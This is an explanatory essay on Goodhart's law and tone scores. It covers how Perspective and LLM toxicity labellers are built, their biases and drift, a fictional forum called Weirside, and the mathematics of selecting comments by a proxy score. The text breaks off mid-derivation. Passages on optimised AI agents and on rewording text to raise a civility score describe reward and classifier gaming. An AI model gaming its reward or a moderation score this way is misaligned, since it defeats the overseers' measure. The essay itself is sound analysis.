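# Goodhart's law and civility metrics: what happens when a community optimises for a measured tone score

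## Goodhart's law, civility and the tone score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while discussing control of the money supply. Writers have since applied it to school examinations, police statistics, hospital stays and the ranking of scientists.

Goodhart's law also applies to attempts to measure how people talk to each other. Forums, newspapers, marketplaces, employers and AI developers collect tone scores, which are numbers that represent how civil, polite, friendly or non-toxic a text or person is. Software generates some of these scores from comments, while others come from people, such as passengers rating a driver's friendliness. The organisation then acts on the score, for example by hiding a comment, paying a bonus or retraining a chatbot.

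On a generous reading, these organisations want conversation in which people treat each other decently and can still disagree, criticise and inform. Nobody can measure that goal directly, so they use the tone score as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the link between the goal and the proxy when someone optimises for the proxy.

### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell wrote

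In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account in Goodhart's voice on a central-banking blog, describes how each country picked the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart said that a regularity seen in past statistics will tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

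According to the same account, the remark was half a joke and based on limited observation. Goodhart later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he was "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of academic articles.

The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of research practice, connects it with examination results. The more everyone expects students to leave with a good degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another.

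The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile argued more broadly that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic when they make decisions, the more open it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force has solved. Where that rate mattered to the police, both the statistic and the quality of justice got worse, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, one researcher believed, burglaries that the prisoner had not committed.

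That last step separates Campbell from the other two. Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relationship breaking down, and Strathern's is about a measure that is no longer informative. Both could hold on a forum where conversation stays as good as ever but the owners can no longer use the score to judge it. Campbell's law implies that the conversation itself gets worse, for example because members withhold criticisms that would cost them points. Evidence that a civility score has stopped tracking civility therefore doesn't show that conversation has deteriorated. People often confuse the two claims. alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, quotes Cat Hicks, who suspects that people who cite Goodhart in the technology industry mostly mean Campbell.

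According to the blog account in Goodhart's voice, an authority that has set a target wants to show that it met the target, and may ignore others' manipulation of the figures. Forum owners might keep this in mind.

### Why a community would want a score

The largest body of evidence that abuse drives people away comes from Wikipedia. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) analysed all 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages. They measured how each editor's activity changed from the 100 days before a toxic comment to the 100 days after, and compared the change with that of similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment. On English Wikipedia, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of about 1.2 active days, which adds up to an estimated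 265 person-years across everyone who had ever received one there. Estimates for the other languages ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French. Newcomers were especially vulnerable, and their chances of continuing to contribute were 1.8 times lower after a toxic response to their first or second contribution.

The comparison cannot prove that the comments caused the losses, because a wider quarrel might lead to both the insult and the departure, as Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge. But they also cite a voluntary 2015 survey in which editors reported the effect themselves. Of those who had witnessed harassment, 20% had stopped contributing for a while and 5% had stopped altogether.

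Someone should read the comments, but there are too many. Dillon and colleagues (2018) note in *Anonymity, politeness, and civility online* that many news outlets have neither the time nor the staff to monitor their forums. Smirnov and colleagues relied on a detection algorithm to find the toxic comments among the millions in their data.

Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, offered publishers such an algorithm, Perspective, in 2017. It scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic (Nieman Lab, *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments*, 2017). The New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia took part in the tests. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists feedback to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers as the intended uses. Overworked comments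 editors have good reason to want all three, even from a tool that makes mistakes.

### Civility, politeness, positivity and toxicity

Tone scores are designed to measure different qualities, including civility, politeness, positivity and toxicity. *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021), a study of rudeness among programmers, points out that civility has no agreed definition. Some authors equate it with politeness. Others follow the political theorist Teresa Bejan, who treats "uncivil" as a much more serious charge than "impolite". A workable definition of civility is treating the others in a discussion with respect, which requires more than polite wording but allows blunt disagreement. Politeness is the use of wording that conventionally signals respect, such as thanks, hedges and greetings. Positivity is narrower still and means using pleasant words. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as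 a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make people leave the discussion.

The example here is a comment on a town's spending plans: "Thanks for the summary, Dan. The plan is a damn disaster, because the flood money is missing. Could you check page 4?" The verdicts below come from an ordinary reader, not from software.

| Quality | How the comment fares |
|---|---|
| Civility | High. It gives a reason and treats Dan as someone able to answer it. |
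| Politeness | Fairly high. It has thanks and an indirect request, with a curse in between. |
| Absence of toxicity | Middling. "Damn disaster" is harsh, though it hits a plan and no person. |
| Positivity | Low. "Disaster" and "missing" outweigh one word of thanks. |

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues measured some of these gaps in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013). They had five people rate each of over 10,000 online requests on a slider from very impolite to very polite, then rescaled the ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Wikipedia requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87, while those that contained positive words averaged only 0.12. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start of a sentence ("Please do not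 remove warnings") averaged −0.30. Software that counted cheerful words would miss much of what the raters considered polite.

Politeness also differs from civility. In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) had two coders classify 268 messages from political newsgroups. A message was impolite if it contained, among other things, name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or shouting in capitals. It was uncivil if it threatened democracy, threatened other people's rights or stereotyped a social group. The coders found 59 impolite messages and 38 uncivil ones, and 80 that were at least one of the two, so only 17 were both. More than half of the uncivil messages (21 of 38) were not impolite, and 42 of the 59 impolite messages were civil. The split depends on Papacharissi's political definition of civility, under which a hostile use of the label "liberal" counts as a stereotype. A broader definition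 would change the numbers, but hardly enough to make the two categories coincide.

Rossini draws a similar distinction in *Beyond Incivility* but uses different labels. Rossini treats incivility as a matter of tone, such as a swear word or an insult that the writer could delete without changing the point. Intolerance is more serious. It lies in the substance of a comment, and a writer can express it calmly. One example is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. A score based only on wording could let that sentence through and flag the comment to Dan. *Beyond Hate* (2026) applies the distinction to automatic moderation, treating uncivil tone and intolerant content separately.

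Researchers often use toxicity scores knowing that they are a stand-in. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) concedes that toxicity and incivility "may not perfectly overlap", but measures incivility with Perspective because the tools for detecting toxicity are well developed. That choice is defensible in a study whose commenters gain nothing from a good score. It is harder to defend in a forum that rewards good scores, because members then have a reason to improve their scores without becoming more civil.

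### An invented forum, and three ways to push on a score

Weirside is a fictional forum where residents of a medium-sized town argue about roads, schools and the council. Software gives every comment a civility score from 0 to 100, based mostly on its wording. The forum shows each score beside its comment and publishes the monthly average on its front page. Its owners use the scores in three ways.

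They use the tone score to select comments. The highest-scoring comments go to the top of each thread, and any comment that scores below 20 waits for a moderator. Real sites do much the same. Coral, whose software runs comment sections for news organisations, lets an editor set a threshold on Perspective's toxicity score, with 0.8 as the default. Selection changes only which comments other people see, not the text of the comments.

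They also show members their scores and reward the good ones. A Weirside member sees the number while typing, and a member who averages above 80 for three months receives a badge. This changes what people write, and wording is the easiest part to change. *Thread With Caution* (2022), a study of a tool that warns users about rising tension, includes a survey on what people do without the tool. Of 47 participants who felt able to tell when a discussion might turn uncivil, 36 said that they then phrase their comments differently. The changes they reported included more polite language (19 participants) and more formal language (17). People evidently make these adjustments even without a reward.

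Lastly, Weirside offers an assistant that drafts replies. Its developers train the underlying language model on the civility score to make higher-scoring drafts more likely.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection, reward or training pushes the score in one direction. Picking the best of ten thousand comments exerts far more pressure than picking the better of two. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a common finding in the literature on AI systems, including those that generate text, that the gap between proxy and goal widens with pressure, whatever the optimiser intends. This could happen at Weirside even if its owners mean well.

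Mild pressure can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for idealised AI agents, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward brings about catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited abilities can use an imperfect reward to improve on present performance. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the harm from strong optimisation depends on the proxy's errors. If huge errors are rare, more optimisation may keep helping, but as they become more common, it becomes useless and eventually harmful. These results are about mathematical models, and the owners of a town forum would have to measure where their forum falls in that range.

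### Four ways the link breaks

The most widely used classification, from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), distinguishes four mechanisms. Weirside could encounter all four.

- Regressional Goodhart: picking the highest scores also picks the cases where the score errs upwards. Weirside's comment of the week is probably a civil one, but its score of 98 probably flatters it, because a lucky phrase helped it to the top.
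- Extremal Goodhart: a score that tracks the goal in ordinary cases stops doing so at extreme values. Among everyday comments, the ones with a word of thanks may well be the more considerate. A comment made up entirely of thanks and compliments scores 100 and tells nobody anything.
- Causal Goodhart: changing the score directly leaves unchanged the thing that used to produce it. If the owners have the software add "Thanks for reading!" to every comment, the average jumps overnight and members treat each other exactly as before.
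- Adversarial Goodhart: people with aims of their own change their behaviour because they know that the score matters. A member who wants tenants out of the town's debates learns to write "With respect, I do wonder whether renters are best placed to judge", and stays clear of the moderators.

The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection, so they would operate at Weirside even if the owners kept the score secret. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable with any inexact measure. The causal kind requires an intervention by whoever runs the measure, and the adversarial kind requires other people with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant see the adversarial kind as the closest match to Campbell's law. They concede that their categories do not correspond exactly to what Goodhart or Campbell had in mind, since neither law began as a formal statement.

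The mechanisms often occur together, and owners can't tell from a rising average which of them caused it. Suppose Weirside's monthly figure climbs from 61 to 74. Members may be treating each other better, they may have learned the phrases that the software scores highly, or the bluntest members may have left. To tell these apart, the owners need a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for changing, such as an anonymous survey that asks members how others on the forum have treated them.

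## How a tone score is made and what it leaves out

Weirside's civility score is fictional, but real websites have used similar scores for years. Perspective, the toxicity tool that Jigsaw launched in 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Researchers have kept using Perspective. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), for example, used it to score posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election.

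Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most companies publish about such products, so outsiders can follow much of the scoring process and see more of its faults. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding from this that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

### From a definition to a decision

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw collected the many examples it needed to turn its definition of a toxic comment into software. Crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label.

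A model trained on such ratings can estimate what share of readers would find a comment toxic. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, seven out of ten people call a comment toxic, and a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. If three in ten raters objected to "damn disaster" in the comment to Dan about the town's spending plans, similar comments should score around 0.3.

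In the version that Rieder and Skop examined, the software first replaced each word with a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. A neural network then learned which words and combinations of words went with toxic labels. For a new comment, it returns a number between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw describes as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. This number doesn't measure how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

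Perspective also offers separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. Another group of scores is based on 16 million moderated comments that the New York Times shared with Jigsaw. One of these estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators are to reject a comment. Rieder and Skop found in interviews that other news outlets used this score too, so they could end up judging their own commenters by the New York Times's rules.

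Finally, the website sets a threshold and decides what happens to a comment that crosses it. Jigsaw advises against moderation without any human involvement, because the models will always make some mistakes. It also advises against "character judgment", in which scores become part of a user's profile. Weirside's badge for members who average above 80 is an example of this.

### Where the number departs from the definition

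Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions did not require both, since they covered comments that were rude or disrespectful "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A rater who found "damn disaster" rude could therefore mark the comment to Dan as toxic without believing that anyone would leave because of it. A model trained on many such labels will detect rudeness whether or not the rudeness does any harm.

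The claim that toxic comments drive people away is also less certain than the definition suggests. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. This result and the finding that Wikipedia editors became less active after receiving a toxic comment could both hold, because bystanders may stay to watch a quarrel that drives its target away. A score assigned to the text alone can't represent both reactions.

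The lack of context matters because people use context when they judge tone. *Incivility Does Not Exist*, a study of attacks by political candidates, found that people considered an attack more uncivil when they had read that the candidate was aggressive or when the surrounding campaign was uncivil. In online discussions, the direction of the effect is less clear. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged more comments toxic when they could see the context. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report the opposite for a set of replies under news articles. The original raters, who saw each reply alone, called 7.2% of them toxic, while a later group who also saw the comment being answered called only 1.2% toxic. Although the two groups may have differed in other ways, a sixfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

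Perspective's scores are also uncalibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Perspective's scores don't correspond to frequencies in this way, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a data set in which half the comments were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in real comment sections. Of the 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance analysed, only 7.6% were called toxic by at least half the raters.

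As a rough calculation, suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in the half-and-half data are toxic. Toxic comments then receive that score 7/3 times as often as harmless ones. If 7.6% of a forum's comments are toxic, the odds that a given comment is toxic are 0.076/0.924, or about 0.08. Multiplying by 7/3 gives odds of 0.19 for a comment that scores 0.7, which is a probability of about 16%. A moderator who treats every comment scoring 0.7 as toxic would be wrong about five times out of six.

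The score for the same text also changed over time. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test how readily language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020, and 21,744 scored above 0.5. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), 11,676 scored above 0.5. By these counts the net drop is 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%.

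Many of the changes were improvements. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some obscene compound words that the old version had missed now scored high. But Jigsaw had told users it could not announce every update, and it did not let them go back to an earlier version. If Weirside used such a tool, an update could raise its monthly average from 61 to 74 even if its members wrote exactly as before.

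### How well it agrees with people

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) typed harmless sentences into Perspective, then added a common swear word ("F" in their table) and compared the scores.

| Sentence | Without the swear word | With it |
|---|---|---|
| You are (F) great | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| I (F) love you | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Food is (F) amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| I am (F) tired | 0.06 | 0.85 |

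The last sentence originally read "I am so tired". The comment "You are F great" would exceed the default threshold of 0.8 in Coral's comment software. These sentences were hand-picked, and the exact scores may no longer hold because Jigsaw has retrained the model since 2018. The scores do fit the rating instructions, whose "or" meant that a swear word could make a compliment toxic.

In a larger test in 2025, summarised by Hartmann and colleagues, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coders' judgements of political incivility in the same tweets. The best result at any threshold was an F1 of 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1 (perfect). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged tweets that the human coders also considered uncivil, and recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged. For example, a tool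 has an F1 of 0.33 if it flags a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags are correct. F1 tends to be lower when incivility is rare, so the same tool might do better on a forum with more open abuse.

The result affects some well-known findings. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade, based on all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the studies that measured incivility with a toxicity score without discussing the difference between the two. The trend could still be real, because a tool that makes the same mistakes every year can show a change in the average. But the score would also have risen if politicians had only started to swear more.

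Television is an even harder test, because a presenter can be uncivil without using any of the vocabulary of a comment section. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had people rate the civility of American news and compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. They concluded that toxicity models were inadequate for analysing incivility in the news.

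Perspective does much better on the kind of text it was built for. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested it on 50,000 news comments, half of them toxic. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones. That makes it a reasonable choice for a forum that mainly wants to catch insults. But the raters who labelled these comments answered much the same question as Jigsaw's own raters, so the test shows that the software reproduces their judgements, not that those judgements capture civility.

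### Whose comments it misjudges

*Lost in Moderation* audits five commercial abuse-detection services, from Jigsaw, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. The auditors could not inspect the software, so they sent it more than five million queries during 2024 and studied the responses. They first measured error rates on four human-labelled datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. The results for Perspective, Jigsaw's service, varied widely.

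| Collection | Contents | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic or hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long news comments, open abuse | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Short texts, open hate | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | Real texts, implied hate and stereotypes | 21.8% | 55% |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implied hate | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Implied hate avoids slurs and obvious group names. For example, one sentence in ToxiGen relates people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Perspective missed three quarters of the implied hate in ToxiGen, the worst result of the five services tested. Hartmann and colleagues advise caution about ToxiGen because so much of it is synthetic, but Perspective also missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC, a collection written by people.

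The threshold was part of the problem. If one picks a hateful and a harmless sentence from ToxiGen at random, Perspective gives the hateful one the higher score about 83% of the time. It therefore distinguishes the two fairly well, but scores most of the sentences so low that few reach the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more implied hate, but it would also flag more harmless comments.

In a second experiment, the auditors compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that one named a minority and the other named the corresponding majority. If the software judged only the rest of the sentence, the two scores should hardly differ. For most minorities, the sentence that named them scored higher, and the effect was strongest and most consistent for LGBTQ people. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. But sentences that named Latin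 American people usually scored lower than those that named white people.

Jigsaw had known about this problem for years. In its own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because words such as "gay" appeared more often in abuse than in ordinary conversation in the training data. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles containing those words as examples of harmless text. This seems to have helped. Two of the auditors read a sample of the services' mistakes and attributed 6% of Perspective's false alarms to the mere mention of a group in a neutral sentence, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services.

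The evidence on dialect and reclaimed slurs is more mixed. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves, often with affection. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* concludes from several earlier studies that Perspective disproportionately flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English. In the audit's sample, dialect accounted for 5% of Perspective's false alarms and reclaimed slurs for none, although the auditors attributed another 23% to slurs in general. The sample may have contained too few reclaimed slurs to show whether Perspective flags them disproportionately.

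Nobody outside Jigsaw can establish where the remaining bias comes from. Jigsaw has published research in which the raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity groups, but it hasn't documented who rated the comments used to train Perspective. The software could flag a dialect too often because of the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments, and each cause would need a different remedy.

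Scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A bilingual member of Weirside could therefore insult someone in Hindi with little effect on their tone score.

### Politeness classifiers

An older type of tone score measures politeness rather than rudeness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used their 2013 politeness ratings to train software that sorts online requests into polite and impolite. They trained it on the quarters of Wikipedia requests that people had rated most and least polite, and left out the middle half.

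A version that used only individual words classified 79.8% of the requests correctly. Adding the markers described by politeness theory, such as thanks, apologies and indirect questions, raised this to 83.8%. A new group of human raters scored 86.7%. The software was less accurate when it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It classified 67.5% of those requests correctly, compared with 80.9% for human raters and 50% for guessing.

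The omitted middle matters when scoring a whole forum. All five original raters agreed on whether a Wikipedia request was polite or impolite for 62% of requests in the lowest-scoring quarter and 51% in the highest-scoring quarter, but only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. Software can come close to human accuracy on requests about which people mostly agree, but people agree less about many ordinary comments. For those comments, the difference between politeness scores of 49 and 54 may mean nothing.

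Later work suggests that software can do much of this scoring from vocabulary alone. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) tested PoliteLex, a word list designed for social media, on the same polite and impolite requests. The list did only slightly worse than the 2013 software. This makes a politeness score easy to compute and explain, but it also lets writers raise their scores easily by changing their word choice.

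### Language models as labellers

With Perspective closing, many researchers and websites will use a language model to score tone instead. A language model can work from a definition in ordinary English, so its users don't have to accept Jigsaw's. In a study of tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, Motte used Perspective as the main measure and added a language model with a custom definition of toxicity. The definition was meant to capture political incivility and explicitly excluded respectful criticism. Users can also give a language model the comment that a reply answers.

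Yue and Vance tested one such model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, by asking it the same question that human raters had answered about 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments, while a majority of raters had called only 7.6% toxic. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, compared with the majority of the others, the rates were 6% and 10%.

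Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic. When "they" replaced "you", it labelled the sentence as not toxic.

Yue and Vance found that comments with many "you"s were flagged more often, even among comments of similar length. Such comments might also be more quarrelsome, so they tested the word itself by replacing "you" with "they" and changing nothing else. Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, this lowered Haiku's flagging rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in comments that contained "they" but no "you" raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

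Among comments in which no rater found even a mild insult, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without a "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more. Haiku may also have flagged some real rudeness that the raters overlooked. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, for example, and many readers would agree with flagging it. But Haiku stopped flagging the comment when "you" was changed to "they", though it is just as insulting about someone else.

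This bias can create a trend where none exists. People say "you" more often as an exchange goes on. Among the harmless comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained "you" or a related form, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity as measured by Haiku rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while toxicity as judged by the human raters fell by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" removed two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the false rise larger, even though this should have supplied the missing context.

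Yue and Vance also prove that labelling errors unrelated to a comment's place in the conversation shrink a trend towards zero but can't create one, because they affect every part of the conversation alike. Errors that become more common from one level to the next do create a trend. In their example, 10% of comments are toxic at every level. A labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments throughout, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of the thread and one percentage point more at each level below. Since 90% of the comments are harmless, the increase in false alarms alone makes toxicity appear to rise by 0.9 percentage points per level.

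The usual way to validate a labeller is to check a sample against human labels, but this can miss an error in the trend. Yue and Vance compared Haiku with Google's Gemma 3, having both flag as many comments as the human raters had. Haiku agreed with the raters more closely, scoring 0.31 against Gemma's 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising through the thread, while Gemma's and the raters' showed it falling.

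All seven language models in the study flagged harmless comments with several "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. The five open models, whose weights anyone can download, distorted the trend less than the two from Anthropic, so the choice of model makes a difference. If Weirside adopted any of the seven, two neighbours planning a street party over forty replies could look more toxic than a series of people complaining without responding to each other.

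### What earns a good score

Several features that improve a tone score, such as cheerful vocabulary, have little to do with treating people with respect. *Lost in Moderation* analysed which words contributed most to Perspective's mistakes by masking words in different combinations and tracking the score. Words that helped hateful sentences in ToxiGen pass as harmless included "lucky", "protect" and "greatest". Words that pushed harmless sentences over the threshold included "queer" and "black". A community member who avoids mentioning certain groups will therefore have fewer problems with the score than one who belongs to such a group and talks about it.

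Indirect wording earns higher politeness scores. In the 2013 ratings, where the average request scored 0, requests with an indirect opening such as "By the way" averaged 0.63. Direct questions averaged −0.27, and requests that insisted on a fact, such as "In fact you did", averaged −0.38. "Could you" and "would you" scored far higher than "can you" and "will you". These conventions are real and people respond to them, but a forum also needs members who ask plain questions and point out errors, and both habits lower the score on this scale.

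A tone score can also leave out an insult because it comes late in a text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that its documentation did not mention.

Some unpleasant behaviour leaves few traces in the wording. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) introduced a set of comments labelled separately for sarcasm, condescension, dismissiveness, unfair generalisations and other attributes. A single toxicity score doesn't show which of these it has detected, if any. A dismissive reply can be short, clean and grammatical, and carefully polite hostility can score even better for tone.

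The writer of the comment to Dan could easily raise its score by changing it to "Thanks so much for the great summary, Dan. By the way, page 4 might perhaps be worth another look." This version removes the curse, "disaster" and "you", and adds praise and two hedges. Dan might find it more pleasant to read, but it leaves out the fact that the flood money is missing.

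## What selecting by score does when nobody is gaming it

Suppose Weirside keeps its scores secret, so that members write as they always have. The owners use the scores only to decide which comments to put at the top of a thread and which to hold back. Anything that goes wrong then comes from the selection itself.

### Picking the top comments

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate regressional Goodhart with a model that splits each score into two parts:

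M = G + error

M is a comment's score, G is how well the comment serves the goal, and the error is everything else that affected the score, such as a lucky phrase. In this illustration, G and the error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Weirside now promotes the top 5% of comments by score.

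1. On any bell curve, the top 5% lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean.
2. The variances of independent quantities add up, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The promoted comments therefore average 2.06 × 1.41 = 2.92 on the score.
3. G and the error contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average half of a high score is G. The promoted comments average 1.46 on the goal.
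4. If the owners could select on G itself, the top 5% would average 2.06.

The score makes the promoted comments look twice as good as they are, but they are still much better than random comments, which average 0. Stricter selection continues to help, and the top 0.1% average 4.76 on the score and 2.38 on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case benign. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and goal among the selected comments shrinks towards zero, but their average on the goal keeps rising.

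The share of a high score that reflects the goal, G, is the variance of G divided by the variance of the measured score, M. That share is a half when the error and G have the same standard deviation, and it would fall to a fifth if the error had twice the standard deviation of G.

### Rare but enormous errors

Real errors may not follow a bell curve, under which an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

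Suppose, as a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, that ten of 10,000 comments at Weirside contain greeting-card verses, which the software overrates by an extra 10 units on the scale above. The people who posted them meant well, and the comments are otherwise average. If the owners promote the top 500 comments, the verses lower the average on the goal only from 1.46 to about 1.44. But if the owners promote only the top ten, they will almost certainly get the ten verses, with an average of 0 on the goal. Without the verses, the top ten would have averaged about 2.4.

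Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider everything that scores above a bar, then raise the bar indefinitely. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of whatever clears the bar also rises indefinitely. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to what random selection would achieve. A score capped at 100 can't have arbitrarily large errors, but ten comments with errors large enough to outrank every good comment would fill Weirside's top ten.

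*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. The effect in the example is strong, because moving from the top 500 to the top ten is harmful.

In one of their models, the goal has a ceiling and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected comments rises and then drops sharply. By a rule of thumb they derive, if score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, their formula implies that a score with a correlation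 of 0.99 would stay informative until the owners were picking about one comment in 50 billion.

The shape of the goal's distribution matters too. In one example where El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a heavy tail as well, selection became harmful only at about one in four million. A good overall correlation therefore doesn't show how far Weirside's owners can trust the score among their top comments, so they have to read those comments to find out.

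### When disagreement lowers the score

In the models so far, the score's error is independent of the comment's actual quality, which limits the damage. A better comment is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the selected comments can't be worse on average than random ones. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* deliberately assumes independence to show that bad outcomes are possible even then. Real tone scores have systematic errors, and some of these errors can make the selected comments worse on average than random ones.

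Suppose a community values courtesy (C) and useful disagreement (D) equally, so the value of a comment is C + D. The software rewards courtesy but treats disagreement as negativity, so the score is C − kD, where k is the size of the penalty. C and D are independent and follow the same bell curve as before. All the numbers are illustrative.

For bell-curve quantities, the average increase in value per extra point of score is the covariance of value and score, which measures how much they move together, divided by the variance of the score.

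1. Courtesy raises both value and score, and contributes 1 to the covariance. Disagreement raises the value but lowers the score, and contributes −k. The covariance is 1 − k.
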